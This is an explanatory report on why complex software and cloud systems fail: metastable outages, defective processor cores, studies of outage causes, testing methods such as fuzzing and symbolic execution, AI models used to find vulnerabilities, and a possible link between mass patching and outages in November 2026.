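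In the last row, all three conditions are gone, and 100 working servers would easily carry the traffic. But only 34 are running, and each receives more than twice what it can handle. Restarting one more reduces the load only to 214 requests a second per server. To recover, the operators must either have at least 75 servers running before they admit the traffic, or cut the traffic to 3,400 requests a second until more servers are running.

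Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. In a metastable failure, a trigger pushes a system into a bad state, and the system stays there after the trigger has gone because something within it sustains the problem. Redirected load can sustain the problem, as can retries, when customers' programs resend failed requests and so add to the load that made them fail.

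*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* describes a life cycle in which rising load first moves a system from a stable state to a vulnerable one. A vulnerable system is still healthy and may run that way for a long time, so its operators may not realise that a modest shock could now bring it down. Once it has failed, recovery usually takes a drastic step such as a reboot or a large cut in load. Most of the features that sustain these failures are ones engineers added to make the system more efficient or reliable.

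AWS had a clear example on the same night as its address failure. Its EC2 service, which rents out virtual computers, keeps a "lease" on each physical server and has to renew it every few minutes. Renewal depended on DynamoDB, which was down, so the leases began to expire. When DynamoDB returned at 2:25 a.m., EC2's management system tried to renew them all. There were so many that the attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m., engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting the management computers to clear their queues. By 5:28, three hours after DynamoDB returned, all the leases were back. Virtual computers that were already running were unaffected, but customers could not start new ones.

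Later that morning, an AWS safety mechanism made the problem worse. Load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, began removing equipment that failed health checks, including some that was healthy but had not yet received its network settings. Engineers restored the capacity by turning off the automatic removal. AWS has since promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove this way.

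Microsoft's outage had most of the signs of a metastable failure. It continued into the night in America, long after the peak that triggered it, and restarted servers failed again when traffic reached them. But engineers ended it by removing the faulty code, which let each server handle more load, so it is hard to say whether holding back traffic would have been enough without that fix.

These failures are more common than the few famous cases suggest. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, identified 22 in public incident reports from companies of many sizes, and attributed at least four of AWS's 15 major outages over a decade to them. Large failures are more likely to be reported publicly, so the study cannot estimate how often metastable failures occur in ordinary systems.

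Bronson and colleagues describe metastable failures as much easier to explain afterwards than to predict. More recent work may make them easier to predict. Haeberlen (2025), in *Modeling Metastability*, proposes a simple model for predicting whether a given system has a metastable failure state. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, combine queueing theory with simulation and emulation to find the conditions under which a service becomes vulnerable. They demonstrate the method on a small example, but a network like Microsoft's has many more mechanisms that can reinforce one another.

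### Processors that get sums wrong

In a large data centre, a few processor cores have manufacturing defects or develop faults with age, and give wrong results for certain operations without reporting an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Error-correcting codes protect data in memory and storage, but they generally do not check the arithmetic inside a core.

In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues at Google (2021) reported finding a few defective cores per several thousand machines. Usually only one core on a chip was defective, and it failed only some of the time, depending on factors such as temperature, voltage and the data. One core consistently made an encryption error that it reversed when decrypting. A test that encrypted and decrypted a file on that core would have passed, but decrypting the file on any other machine would have produced gibberish.

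Meta found a faulty processor core while investigating missing files. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that calculated each file's size before decompressing it. For some files, the core gave a size of zero, so the program skipped them as empty. The engineers traced the error to the core's calculation of 1.1 to the power of 53, rounded down, which returned 0 instead of 156. The same core correctly returned 142 for 1.1 to the power of 52. Because the fault was in the hardware, no review of the program's code could have found it.

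In a larger survey at Alibaba, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested more than a million processors and found that about 3.6 in every 10,000 were defective. At that rate, a group of 10,000 processors would have about a 97% chance of containing at least one defective processor.

AI training is particularly exposed to hardware errors because thousands of chips work on one calculation for weeks and repeatedly combine their results. During 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 graphics processors, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions and attributed six to silent data corruption, or one every nine days. Google likewise wrote in its 2023 report on its Gemini models that it expected such errors to affect training every week or two. Meta could count only the errors it noticed, so the true number may be higher.

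How much damage these errors do is less clear. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran the same training on healthy machines and on machines known to be defective. The errors in individual calculations were mostly small, but they could leave the model with different final weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and some caused sudden jumps in its measured error during training. Training has many acceptable outcomes, so a model with different weights is not necessarily worse, and nobody can detect the corruption by comparing the finished model with a single correct one. Wrong arithmetic and faults in the software that serves a finished model can also affect its answers to users.

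### Why these failures are hard to reproduce

NATS's flight plan stopped the program every time, so engineers who had the plan could reproduce the failure at will. A saved input is much less useful when the failure depends on timing, load or a particular piece of hardware. After the first overdose in Tyler, AECL's engineers could not reproduce Malfunction 54. A second fatal overdose followed three weeks later. The hospital's physicist and the same operator then found, through repeated experiments, that the error appeared only when the operator edited the prescription quickly. When the physicist first told AECL, its engineer still could not reproduce the error because he was typing too slowly.

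Investigating a race condition can hide it. Adding code to record what each process is doing slows the processes down, which may change the order of events enough to prevent the failure. Programmers call a bug that disappears under observation a "heisenbug". One remedy is to run the software in a simulation that controls the timing of events and can replay it.

Testing for failures under load requires a system that resembles the real one in size, hardware and traffic, which may cost nearly as much as the real system. AWS already tested EC2 at scale, but after its outage it added tests of the recovery process that had collapsed. Errors caused by a defective core are hard to reproduce because the program will run correctly on almost any other machine. Once Meta's engineers had found the defective core, they could reproduce the error with a short program. Before that, moving the work elsewhere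 would have stopped the failure without fixing its cause.

Repeating a test gives weak evidence that a rare timing fault is gone. If a race condition causes a failure in one run out of 10,000, a thousand reruns have about a 90% chance of all passing even if the programmer hasn't fixed it.

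## What do studies of many failures show about their causes?

Researchers have reviewed hundreds of fault reports and outages and counted their causes, because a few famous failures cannot show which causes are common.

### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

Most collections of software faults do not record how much people used the program, so nobody can calculate how often each fault caused trouble. IBM's records from the 1970s are an exception because the company charged by machine use, as Jones (2020) points out in *What do we know about software reliability?*

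Edward Adams analysed these records in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984). The records covered faults that customers reported from 1975 to 1980, according to Ladkin's *Taking Software Seriously* (2005). Adams estimated how long one machine would run, on average, before it met each fault, and sorted the faults into eight classes. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reprints his results for nine products. The results are similar across products, and the table shows those for one. Its last column, calculated from these figures, shows how failures would divide among the classes if all the faults were present at once.

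| Average running time before one machine meets the fault | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 34.2% | 0.7% |
| 1,580 years | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 17.8% | 3.4% |
| 160 years | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 5.0% | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 1.2% | 23.1% |
| 1.6 years | 0.7% | 42.5% |

About a third of the faults are in the rarest class, but they cause less than 1% of the failures. The two most frequent classes contain fewer than 2% of the faults and cause about two-thirds of the failures. Shares of faults and shares of failures are easy to confuse. Ladkin, for instance, treats the rarest third of the faults as the source of a third of the failures.

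Removing one of the rarest faults prevents one failure in 5,000 years of use. About 3,200 such repairs would prevent as many failures as removing a single fault from the most frequent class, and each repair may introduce a new fault. Adams therefore concluded that once code had accumulated hundreds of months of use, the typical customer should usually wait for a problem to occur before installing a fix.

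Debugging becomes less and less productive for the same reason. Frequent faults tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and removing them helps less. In Littlewood's figures for a command and control system, the average time between failures was 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing. After nearly twelve times as much testing, it was less than four times as long.

Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, explain this mathematically. A fault that causes failures at a rate ε has a probability of e^(−εt) of surviving t tests, which falls quickly. But a large program contains faults with very different rates. If the number of faults with a rate near ε is proportional to 1/ε, as it roughly is among the rarer faults in Adams's data, the program's total failure rate is

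∫ ε · (k/ε) · e^(−εt) dε ≈ k/t,

where k is a constant. To halve the failure rate, the testers must do as much testing again as they have done since the beginning.

The 5,000-year figure is an estimate based on many machines over a few years, and it describes the mainframes of that time. Every failure counts equally in the table's last column, so it cannot show whether the rare faults did the most damage.

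### How many conditions must coincide

A fault may be rare because several conditions must coincide to trigger it. For example, a microwave oven might fail when its power is on high and its timer is set to 20 minutes, which is two conditions. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted such conditions in 329 error reports from the development and testing of a NASA system for scientific data, and compared the reports with earlier studies of other software.

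One of those studies covered 342 medical device recalls, 109 of which had reports detailed enough to count the conditions. Testing every pair of settings would have detected 97% of the faults in those 109 recalls, and the most complicated fault needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from NIST, the American standards institute where Kuhn worked, still gives a range of one to six conditions for all or nearly all failures. The flight plan that stopped NATS's program had six attributes, which puts it at the upper end of that range.

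Kuhn and colleagues did not find that failures in finished products needed more conditions than those in unfinished ones, even though testing removes the easy faults. Failures in the medical devices needed fewer conditions than those in the unfinished NASA system, but the devices ran much smaller programs, so the comparison is weak evidence about what happens to one program as it matures. Kuhn and colleagues also caution that their approach may work less well for software whose failures depend on the order of events.

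### Errors the software had already detected

The order of events matters a great deal in data-centre software. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied a random sample of 198 serious failures in Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis, five widely used systems that store or process data across many machines. They drew the sample from the developers' records, examined the discussions, logs and code, and reproduced 73 of the failures.

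Of the 198 failures, 77% needed more than one event, such as starting a service or losing contact with a machine, but 90% needed no more than three. The order of events mattered in 88% of the failures that needed several. Engineers could reproduce 77% of the failures with a unit test, a short program that exercises one part of the software. Three machines were enough to trigger 98% of the 198 failures, although the original systems often had far more.

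Forty-eight of the failures were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost normal access to the system or lost their data. In 92% of these, the software detected an error that need not have been fatal but then handled it wrongly. The same was true of only 25% of the less serious failures. The table shows what went wrong in the catastrophic cases.

| Cause | Share of catastrophic failures |
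|---|---|
| The error handler ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| The handler shut everything down because it caught too broad a range of errors | 8% |
| The handler contained a note such as "TODO" | 2% |
| The handler had another fault that would have appeared as soon as a test ran that code | 23% |
| The handler had a more complex fault | 34% |
| The failure did not come from wrong error handling | 8% |

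In the "TODO" case, a programmer had not finished the code for handling restarts of a central component. Such restarts were rare, but one left jobs hanging across a cluster of 4,000 machines. In one of the more complex faults, a client computer with corrupted memory reported that almost every block of data it read was damaged. The central server accepted the reports without checking them and marked the blocks as lost for everyone. Cloudflare's outage in November 2025 followed the same general pattern, since its new proxy detected that the feature file was too large and then crashed.

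### Outages of whole services

Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016), in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, studied whole internet services rather than individual programs. They searched news reports and companies' own accounts for 32 popular services, including Gmail and Netflix, and found 597 unplanned outages from 2009 to 2015. They could not find a cause for 355 of these, and many of the others had several causes. Upgrades made up 16% of the causes they identified, network problems 15%, bugs 15%, configuration mistakes 10% and excess load 9%.

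These services had spare equipment that should have taken over. But recovery requires a service to detect the problem, switch over correctly and have a working backup, and Gunawi and colleagues found failures at each of these steps. One service monitored surges in reading and writing but not in login requests. Another moved its traffic to a data centre whose caches (stores of recently used data) were empty, which overloaded the database behind them. In several cases, the backup machines had the same bug as the machines they were meant to replace.

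For *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), Chen, Yan and colleagues used Microsoft's internal records, so their sample did not depend on news coverage. They studied incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 in services that run models such as GPT-4, and examined the most serious ones in detail. Company policy prevented them from publishing how many of these they examined. Poor performance accounted for 49.8% of the serious incidents, deployment failures for 35.7% and invalid output from the model for 14.5%.

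Code bugs caused 21.5% of these incidents, but engineers resolved only 7.6% of them by changing code. To restore a service quickly, they often return to an earlier version instead. People, rather than automatic monitors, detected 38.3% of all the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. Chen and colleagues say this is partly because almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview. They add that many of the monitors came from other kinds of service and did not suit AI. For example, users rather than monitors often reported invalid output.

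Combining these percentages into a single ranking of causes would be a mistake. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, a 2026 review of research on cloud reliability, warns that results from such studies are not comparable because the systems, workloads and measures differ.

### How a nearly invisible fault can have a simple trigger

Adams found faults that would each cause a failure on a given machine only once in thousands of years, whereas Yuan and colleagues found catastrophic failures that simple tests could have prevented. These findings are compatible because a simple trigger can be rare. For example, a payroll program that fails only on 31 December of a leap year has a single trigger, but it works on 1,460 of every 1,461 days.

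Faults in error-handling code are especially well hidden because that code seldom runs. Suppose an error handler is empty, and the error it should handle occurs once in ten years on any one machine. A tester with a single machine will probably never see the fault, but in a cluster of 4,000 machines the error will occur about once a day. A tester who causes the error deliberately will see the failure on the first attempt.

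A nearly invisible fault can also become obvious when people start using the program differently. Brady and colleagues show that debugging removes only as many faults as it must for the program to pass its tests. Faults that the tests don't reach remain, and a later change in use may trigger them. CrowdStrike's program worked for months until somebody wrote a rule that depended on the 21st field.

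Simple tests will still miss some faults. About a quarter of the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied did not occur every time, even when the triggering events happened in the right order.

### Hindsight and missing failures

Yuan and colleagues could reproduce 77% of the failures with a unit test, so these failures were easy to repeat, but they were not necessarily easy to find beforehand. Someone writing a unit test for a known failure already knows which events to include and in what order.

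Their claim about error handling has better support, because they also looked for undiscovered faults. They wrote a tool called Aspirator, which searches code for the trivial mistakes behind 35% of the catastrophic failures, and ran it on nine distributed systems. It found 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices, and developers fixed or confirmed 143 of these. So engineers could have recognised many of these mistakes without waiting for a disaster. But the results also suggest that such mistakes are common in systems that work, so finding one is weak evidence that it will ever cause serious harm.

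Investigators can guard against hindsight bias by asking why a failure happened when it did. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes 22 silent failures in a system built on a language model. For each failure, investigators had to identify which individually harmless conditions had coincided for the first time, and to separate the trigger from the flaw that spread the failure and the gap that hid it. This makes it harder to stop at the first simple cause, though it does not remove hindsight bias.

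Failures missing from the data are a more serious problem, because researchers can count only what somebody noticed and recorded. In the medical device study, 233 of the 342 recalls lacked enough detail to analyse. If simple triggers are easier to describe than complicated ones, the remaining 109 recalls make triggers look simpler than they are.

The way Yuan and colleagues defined a catastrophe may also have affected their results. Their sample included 44 failures that produced incorrect results, but only one counted as catastrophic. A definition based on lost access or lost data is more likely to include crashes, which often pass through error-handling code, than silent failures, which may never raise an error. The researchers also acknowledge that they could not see the many errors that programs handled correctly, so their figures do not show how often a mishandled error leads to disaster.

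Public records of outages depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis* (2019) reports that cloud providers often say little or nothing about their failures, and sometimes do not admit them. Openness can therefore make a company look unreliable. One social network in the sample of Gunawi and colleagues had the highest annual count, 23 outages, mostly because it announced them itself. More recent collections have the same problem. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) contains 950 public incident reports from five cloud systems, and 429 of them come from the software company Atlassian.

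### Are such accidents normal?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his study of the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow offered an explanation for why failures persist despite precautions. In a complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, events follow one another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people have little chance to intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will sooner or later have an accident in which small failures combine. He called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, not because they are frequent. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add complexity.

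The cloud outages give this argument some support. The redundant DNS Enactors at AWS and the rerouting of traffic at Microsoft were precautions that each contributed to an outage.

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the investigation of the Therac-25 accidents, rejects the conclusion that such accidents are inevitable. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens when the people and mechanisms controlling a system fail to keep its behaviour within safe limits, which can happen even if every component works as designed. Engineers can define those limits beforehand and build controls to enforce them. The Therac-20's hardware interlocks were one such control, and they worked even though nobody knew about the software fault. Engineers can also improve safety without adding redundant parts, for example by choosing a simpler or more loosely coupled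 design.

Leveson has the stronger case for the failures that came from empty or unfinished error handlers, since a programmer could have corrected those without making the system more complex. Perrow's account fits the more complex third of the catastrophic failures better. Even for those failures, an investigator can nearly always name a control that would have prevented the accident, but this may only be hindsight. Perrow's claim is also hard to refute, because a system that has run safely for years may not have had its accident yet. A fair test would compare the failure rates of similar systems that differ in complexity and coupling, but the public record is too incomplete for that.

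## How do engineers find inputs that nobody thought of?

A test exposes a fault only if its input triggers the fault and a person or program detects that the result is wrong. Some testing methods help find such inputs, and others help check the results.

To compare them, consider an image parser, a program that reads an image file and extracts its contents. Each file contains a four-byte identification number. The parser crashes if that number is 1,511,506,920, whose four bytes are 90, 23, 195 and 232, and works for every other value.

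### Boundary values and combinations

Programmers often make mistakes at the edge of a range, such as writing "less than" where they meant "at most". In boundary value testing, the tester lists the program's limits and tries the values on either side of each. For the four-byte field, these would include 0, 1 and 4,294,967,295, the largest number that fits. The method needs very few tests and would have found the fault in Cloudflare's proxy, which failed above 200 features. It won't find the fault in the parser, because nothing about 1,511,506,920 marks it as a limit.

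Some limits are hard to see because they lie inside a calculation. In 2006, Joshua Bloch, a software engineer at Google, described one in Java's standard routine for searching a sorted list. To find the middle of a range, the routine added the positions of its two ends and halved the sum. In a list of more than about a billion items, the sum could overflow and become negative. The fault had been there for about nine years. Testing the obvious boundaries, such as an empty list and a list with one item, would not have revealed it.

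Engineers use combination testing to look for faults that depend on several settings at once. A program with 20 yes-or-no settings has 190 pairs of settings, and each pair can be set in four ways, which makes 760 combinations. Eight tests can cover them all, starting with one in which every setting is off, which covers the case where both settings in a pair are off. Each setting is then on in exactly four of the other seven tests, with a different four for each setting. Any two settings are both on in at least one test, because two groups of four out of seven must overlap. Each is also on in at least one test where the other is off, because their groups differ. There are 35 ways to choose four tests from seven, so eight tests can cover up to 35 settings this way.

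The saving shrinks as more conditions have to coincide. Six yes-or-no settings have 64 combinations, so eight tests can cover at most an eighth of them. The method also covers only the values that a tester lists, and CrowdStrike's tests listed only wildcards for the field that later failed. For the parser, a tester could treat each of the four bytes as a setting with 256 values. Covering every pair of byte values would take 65,536 tests, and together they would have only a one in 65,536 chance of including the fatal number.

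### Random inputs and fuzzing

In the late 1980s, Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin was using a computer over a telephone line during a storm. Noise on the line added stray characters to his commands, and he was surprised at how many programs crashed. For *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1990), Miller, Fredriksen and So wrote a program called "fuzz" to produce random characters, fed its output to almost 90 standard Unix programs, and recorded which ones crashed or stopped responding. Roughly a quarter to a third of the programs failed on each version of Unix they tested. Many of the faults were simple, such as writing past the end of an array.

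Random testing takes little effort and doesn't depend on the tester's assumptions, but it rarely gets past a check that few inputs satisfy. If a parser crashes on only one value of a four-byte field, each random value has a one in 2^32 chance, or about one in 4.3 billion, of triggering the crash. At 10,000 tries a second, finding it would take five days on average. With an eight-byte field, it would take 58 million years.

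Coverage-guided fuzzing reduces the search by keeping inputs that make some progress. The best-known early tool was American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which the security researcher Michał Zalewski released in 2013. It works like this:

1. The tester compiles the program with extra instructions that record which branches of the code each run reaches.
2. The fuzzer starts with a few sample files.
3. It picks a file and makes small random changes, such as altering a byte or copying a block.
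4. It runs the program on the result. If the run reaches a new branch, the fuzzer keeps the file as a starting point for further changes, and otherwise discards it.
5. It saves any file that causes a crash, then returns to step 3.

Suppose the parser compares the field with the fatal number one byte at a time. When the field's first byte is 90, the program checks the second byte, which is a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps the file. If the fuzzer changes only the right byte, each byte takes 256 random tries on average, and the whole number takes about a thousand. If it also has to choose at random among the file's 1,000 bytes, it needs about a million tries, which still takes less than two minutes.

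But most programs compare all four bytes in a single instruction. A file with three correct bytes then follows the same path as a file with none, so the fuzzer gets no feedback that it is closer. Newer fuzzers solve this by splitting the comparison into four, one for each byte. Some also record the two values that the program compares and copy one of them into the file, which can find the fatal number in a few tries.

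Fuzzers can use feedback to build complicated inputs. In 2014, Zalewski gave AFL a program that reads JPEG images and a starting file containing only the word "hello". After about six hours, AFL had produced a valid image. Google's free service OSS-Fuzz has run fuzzers continuously on open-source software since 2016. By May 2025, it had helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs.

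A fuzzer can still miss many faults. It tests only the code called by its harness, a small program that passes each input to the software under test. It also tends not to keep trying different values in a branch it has already reached. If only one exact number triggers a fault in that branch, and no comparison in the code reveals that number, the fuzzer can find the fault only by chance.

### Solving for the input

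Symbolic execution works out the input from the code. The tool runs the parser on an unknown x instead of a number. When the code tests whether x equals 1,511,506,920, the tool follows both branches and records the condition for each. It then gives each path's conditions to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values satisfying all of them. For the branch that crashes, the solver immediately returns 1,511,506,920. The solver can also reverse simple arithmetic, so if the parser crashed when 3x + 1 equalled 100, it would return 33.

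In *KLEE* (2008), Cadar, Dunbar and Engler applied the method to 452 real programs, with more than 430,000 lines of code in total, and found 56 serious bugs. Three of these were in Coreutils, a set of basic Unix commands, and developers had missed them for over 15 years.

The main obstacle is the number of paths. Twenty independent yes-or-no branches in a row give more than a million paths, and a loop can add a new one each time it repeats. Solvers also fail on calculations designed to be hard to reverse. If the parser applied a cryptographic hash to a long field before comparing it, no solver could practically recover the right value. Engineers often combine the two methods, using a fuzzer to cover most of the program quickly and a solver for the branches where the fuzzer gets stuck.

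| Method | Tries needed to find the parser's fatal number | What defeats the method |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary values | Not found | A value far from any known limit |
| All pairs of byte values | 65,536 tests, with a 1 in 65,536 chance of success | A fault that needs more than two conditions |
| Blind random testing | About 4.3 billion | Any demanding check |
| Feedback on each matching byte | About 1,000 | A comparison that gives no partial credit |
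| Symbolic execution | One, after analysis of the code | Too many paths, or a calculation that is hard to reverse |

### The oracle problem

Now suppose the fatal number makes the parser swap red and blue instead of crashing. A fuzzer could produce the same file just as quickly, but it would miss the error because it has no test oracle for the picture's colours, a limitation testers call the oracle problem.

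One response is to turn silent errors into crashes. A sanitizer is a set of checks that the compiler adds to a program to stop it as soon as it makes a certain kind of error, such as misusing memory. The Heartbleed fault in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, let attackers read a server's memory, including passwords, without causing a crash. The fault was in service for about two years before developers discovered it in 2014. In 2015, the journalist Hanno Böck showed that AFL combined with a sanitizer could find it within hours. But a sanitizer would not help with the parser, because it does not check colours.

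In property-based testing, the programmer writes a rule that every correct output must obey, and a tool checks the rule on many generated inputs. For the parser, the tool can generate a random picture, write it to a file, read it back and compare the result with the original. The tester doesn't need a list of correct answers. Claessen and Hughes popularized the approach with the tool described in *QuickCheck* (2000). When a rule fails, such tools also simplify the input step by step while the failure persists, so the programmer may get a list of two numbers rather than two hundred.

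The rule has to be strong enough to exclude wrong programs. A sorting program that always returns an empty list satisfies the rule that its output must be in order. A tester who generates pictures at random would also still need billions of them to hit the fatal number. But writing rules can expose mistakes that no test of the code alone would find. When Hughes's company tested car software for Volvo against an industry standard, it found more than 200 problems, over 100 of which were in the standard itself.

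Differential testing gives the same input to several programs that should agree. Yang, Chen and colleagues used it on compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs that avoid operations whose result the C standard leaves undefined. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If one checksum differed from the rest, the compiler responsible was probably wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid programs.

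Comparing programs cannot reveal a mistake that they all share. Yang and colleagues never saw a majority of compilers agree on a wrong result, but they would have missed any case in which every compiler did. Many programs also cannot be tested this way because nobody has written a second program that does the same job.

Metamorphic testing needs only one program. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks for that effect. For example, a tester can check that a program returns the same sine for 1.2 and π − 1.2 without knowing the correct value. Le, Afshari and Su applied this idea to compilers in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (2014). They ran a program on a certain input, noted which lines did not run, and deleted some of them. The shortened program should give the same result on that input, so a different result meant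 the compiler was at fault. They reported 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM this way. A metamorphic test misses errors that preserve the relation it checks, so a program that always returned twice the correct sine would pass the sine test.

These methods are also useful for learned systems, because a tester can check whether the answer stays the same after an irrelevant change to the question, even if nobody has specified the right answer.

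### Simulating a whole system

A file alone cannot reproduce a failure that depends on timing. Deterministic simulation makes the timing an input too. The developers of FoundationDB, a database that runs across many machines, built such a simulator before the database itself. All the simulated machines run in one process, with an artificial clock, network and disks. A single number, the seed, determines every random choice.

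The simulator delays messages, cuts connections, fills disks and restarts machines while simulated customers use the database. It then checks rules that should always hold, for instance that transfers between accounts have not changed the total amount of money. If a check fails, the developer can run the same seed again and see the same events in the same order. Even if a fault appears only once in 10,000 runs, the developer can replay that run and add code to observe it without disturbing the timing.

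Such a simulator could have delayed one of AWS's DNS Enactors between its check and its update, which is how the address failure of October 2025 began. But it finds only problems that its artificial network, disks and machines can reproduce. It cannot show how real processors behave when 64 cores compete for a lock, so it would probably have missed the fault that stopped Microsoft's email servers. It is also hard to add to an existing program, because any ordinary clock or outside service can make two runs differ. After a repair, a passing run with the old seed is weak evidence that the fault is gone, because the new code may only have changed the order of events.

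### AI models as fault finders

An experienced programmer can spot a fault by reading the code, but nobody can read millions of lines with equal care. Language models now do much of this reading. Developers typically give the model the source code and a computer to work on. The model looks for suspicious code, writes an input that would trigger the suspected fault, and runs the program to check.

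*From Naptime to Big Sleep* (2024) describes an early success in which Google's system found a memory error in the database program SQLite before the code reached an official release. Google then ran the fuzzer AFL on the same code for 150 CPU-hours without finding the error. SQLite had been fuzzed for years, but that fuzzing never covered the faulty code because the existing harnesses either left out the relevant component or used an older version of it.

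In August 2025, DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of a contest for automated systems that combine language models with conventional tools. The systems found 54 of the 63 faults that the organisers had planted, repaired 43 of them, and also found 18 real faults. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software. In March, Mozilla and Anthropic reported 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser from two weeks of work, 14 of them of high severity. Mozilla had fuzzed Firefox for many years, but it said the model had found kinds of logic error that its fuzzers had not.

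One of Anthropic's examples from February shows how reading code helps. CGIF, a library that creates GIF images, relied on compressed data being smaller than the original, which it nearly always is. But the compression method keeps a table of patterns and inserts a special code whenever the table fills up, so a carefully chosen image can grow when compressed and overrun the memory reserved for it. A fuzzer could run every line and branch in CGIF without producing such an image. Claude found the bug by reasoning about how the compression works.

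In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a fault in FFmpeg, a video library that many programs use. Like the parser's fault, it depends on an exact number. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and records which slice each part belongs to, using the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". Real videos have few slices per frame. But if a frame has 65,536 slices, one of them is numbered 65,535, and FFmpeg confuses it with the marker and writes outside its memory. The mistake dated from 2003, and a change in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. According to Anthropic, automated testing tools had run the affected line five million times. Fuzzing had covered this code, but not with the slice count that triggers the fault. The same model found a 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

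False alarms are a serious problem, because a person has to check each report. In May 2025, the security researcher Sean Heelan tested OpenAI's o3 model on a part of the Linux kernel that contained a known fault. It found the fault in 8 of 100 runs and made 28 false reports. When he gave it about 12,000 lines of code instead of 3,300, it found the fault in only 1 of 100 runs, although its output also revealed a previously unknown fault.

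The developers of curl, a tool for transferring data, have received both worthless and useful bug reports produced with AI. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about a fifth of that year's security reports were worthless AI-generated text, and that only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability. Curl stopped paying rewards for reports in January 2026. Yet in the autumn of 2025, a researcher who used AI tools carefully had sent the project a list that led to about 50 repairs. When Mythos examined curl in 2026, its report listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed, but the maintainers accepted only one, of low severity.

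Anthropic's own figures look better. Its human reviewers examined 198 of Mythos Preview's reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. The two results are not directly comparable, because curl had already been through heavy fuzzing and AI reviews, which left less to find. The people who send the reports also matter, since they can include an input that reproduces a crash, which is easy to check, or send only a plausible description of a danger, which can waste hours.

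The oracle problem applies here too. Anthropic concentrated on memory errors in its February work partly because a crash or a sanitizer can confirm them. The large counts therefore show that models are good at finding these faults. They provide much less evidence about whether models can find silent wrong answers, because recognizing one requires knowing what the program was supposed to do.

### Did patching cause the outages of November 2026?

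Every fault found still needs a repair, and the repair can cause a new failure. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, outages affected Microsoft's email service, US air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). Some officials suggested that a surge in security repairs, or patches, was partly responsible.

Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said on 17 November that many organisations were patching and upgrading old systems, and that taking systems down and bringing them back up causes outages like the recent ones (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). He said companies were doing this "on much larger scale" than before (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*). Senator Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chairman of the Senate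 Intelligence Committee, added that AI was finding vulnerabilities so fast that organisations had to fix many at once.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio was more cautious, saying that patching sometimes created "short-term disruption", according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). But he also called the events "completely unrelated", according to ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026), and Clayton told a House committee that nothing indicated a link between them. These statements are compatible because separate failures can become more frequent for the same reason.

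There is good evidence that patching had increased. The Straits Times cites a count by the security company Qualys that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in repairing flaws that Mythos exposed. If every fix had the same small chance of breaking something, 20 times as many fixes would cause 20 times as many failures. The real increase should be smaller, because Microsoft delivers many fixes in a single update. But several security specialists told reporters that staff no longer had time to test every patch fully, which would make each one more likely to fail. They were describing a general danger, though, and had not investigated these outages.

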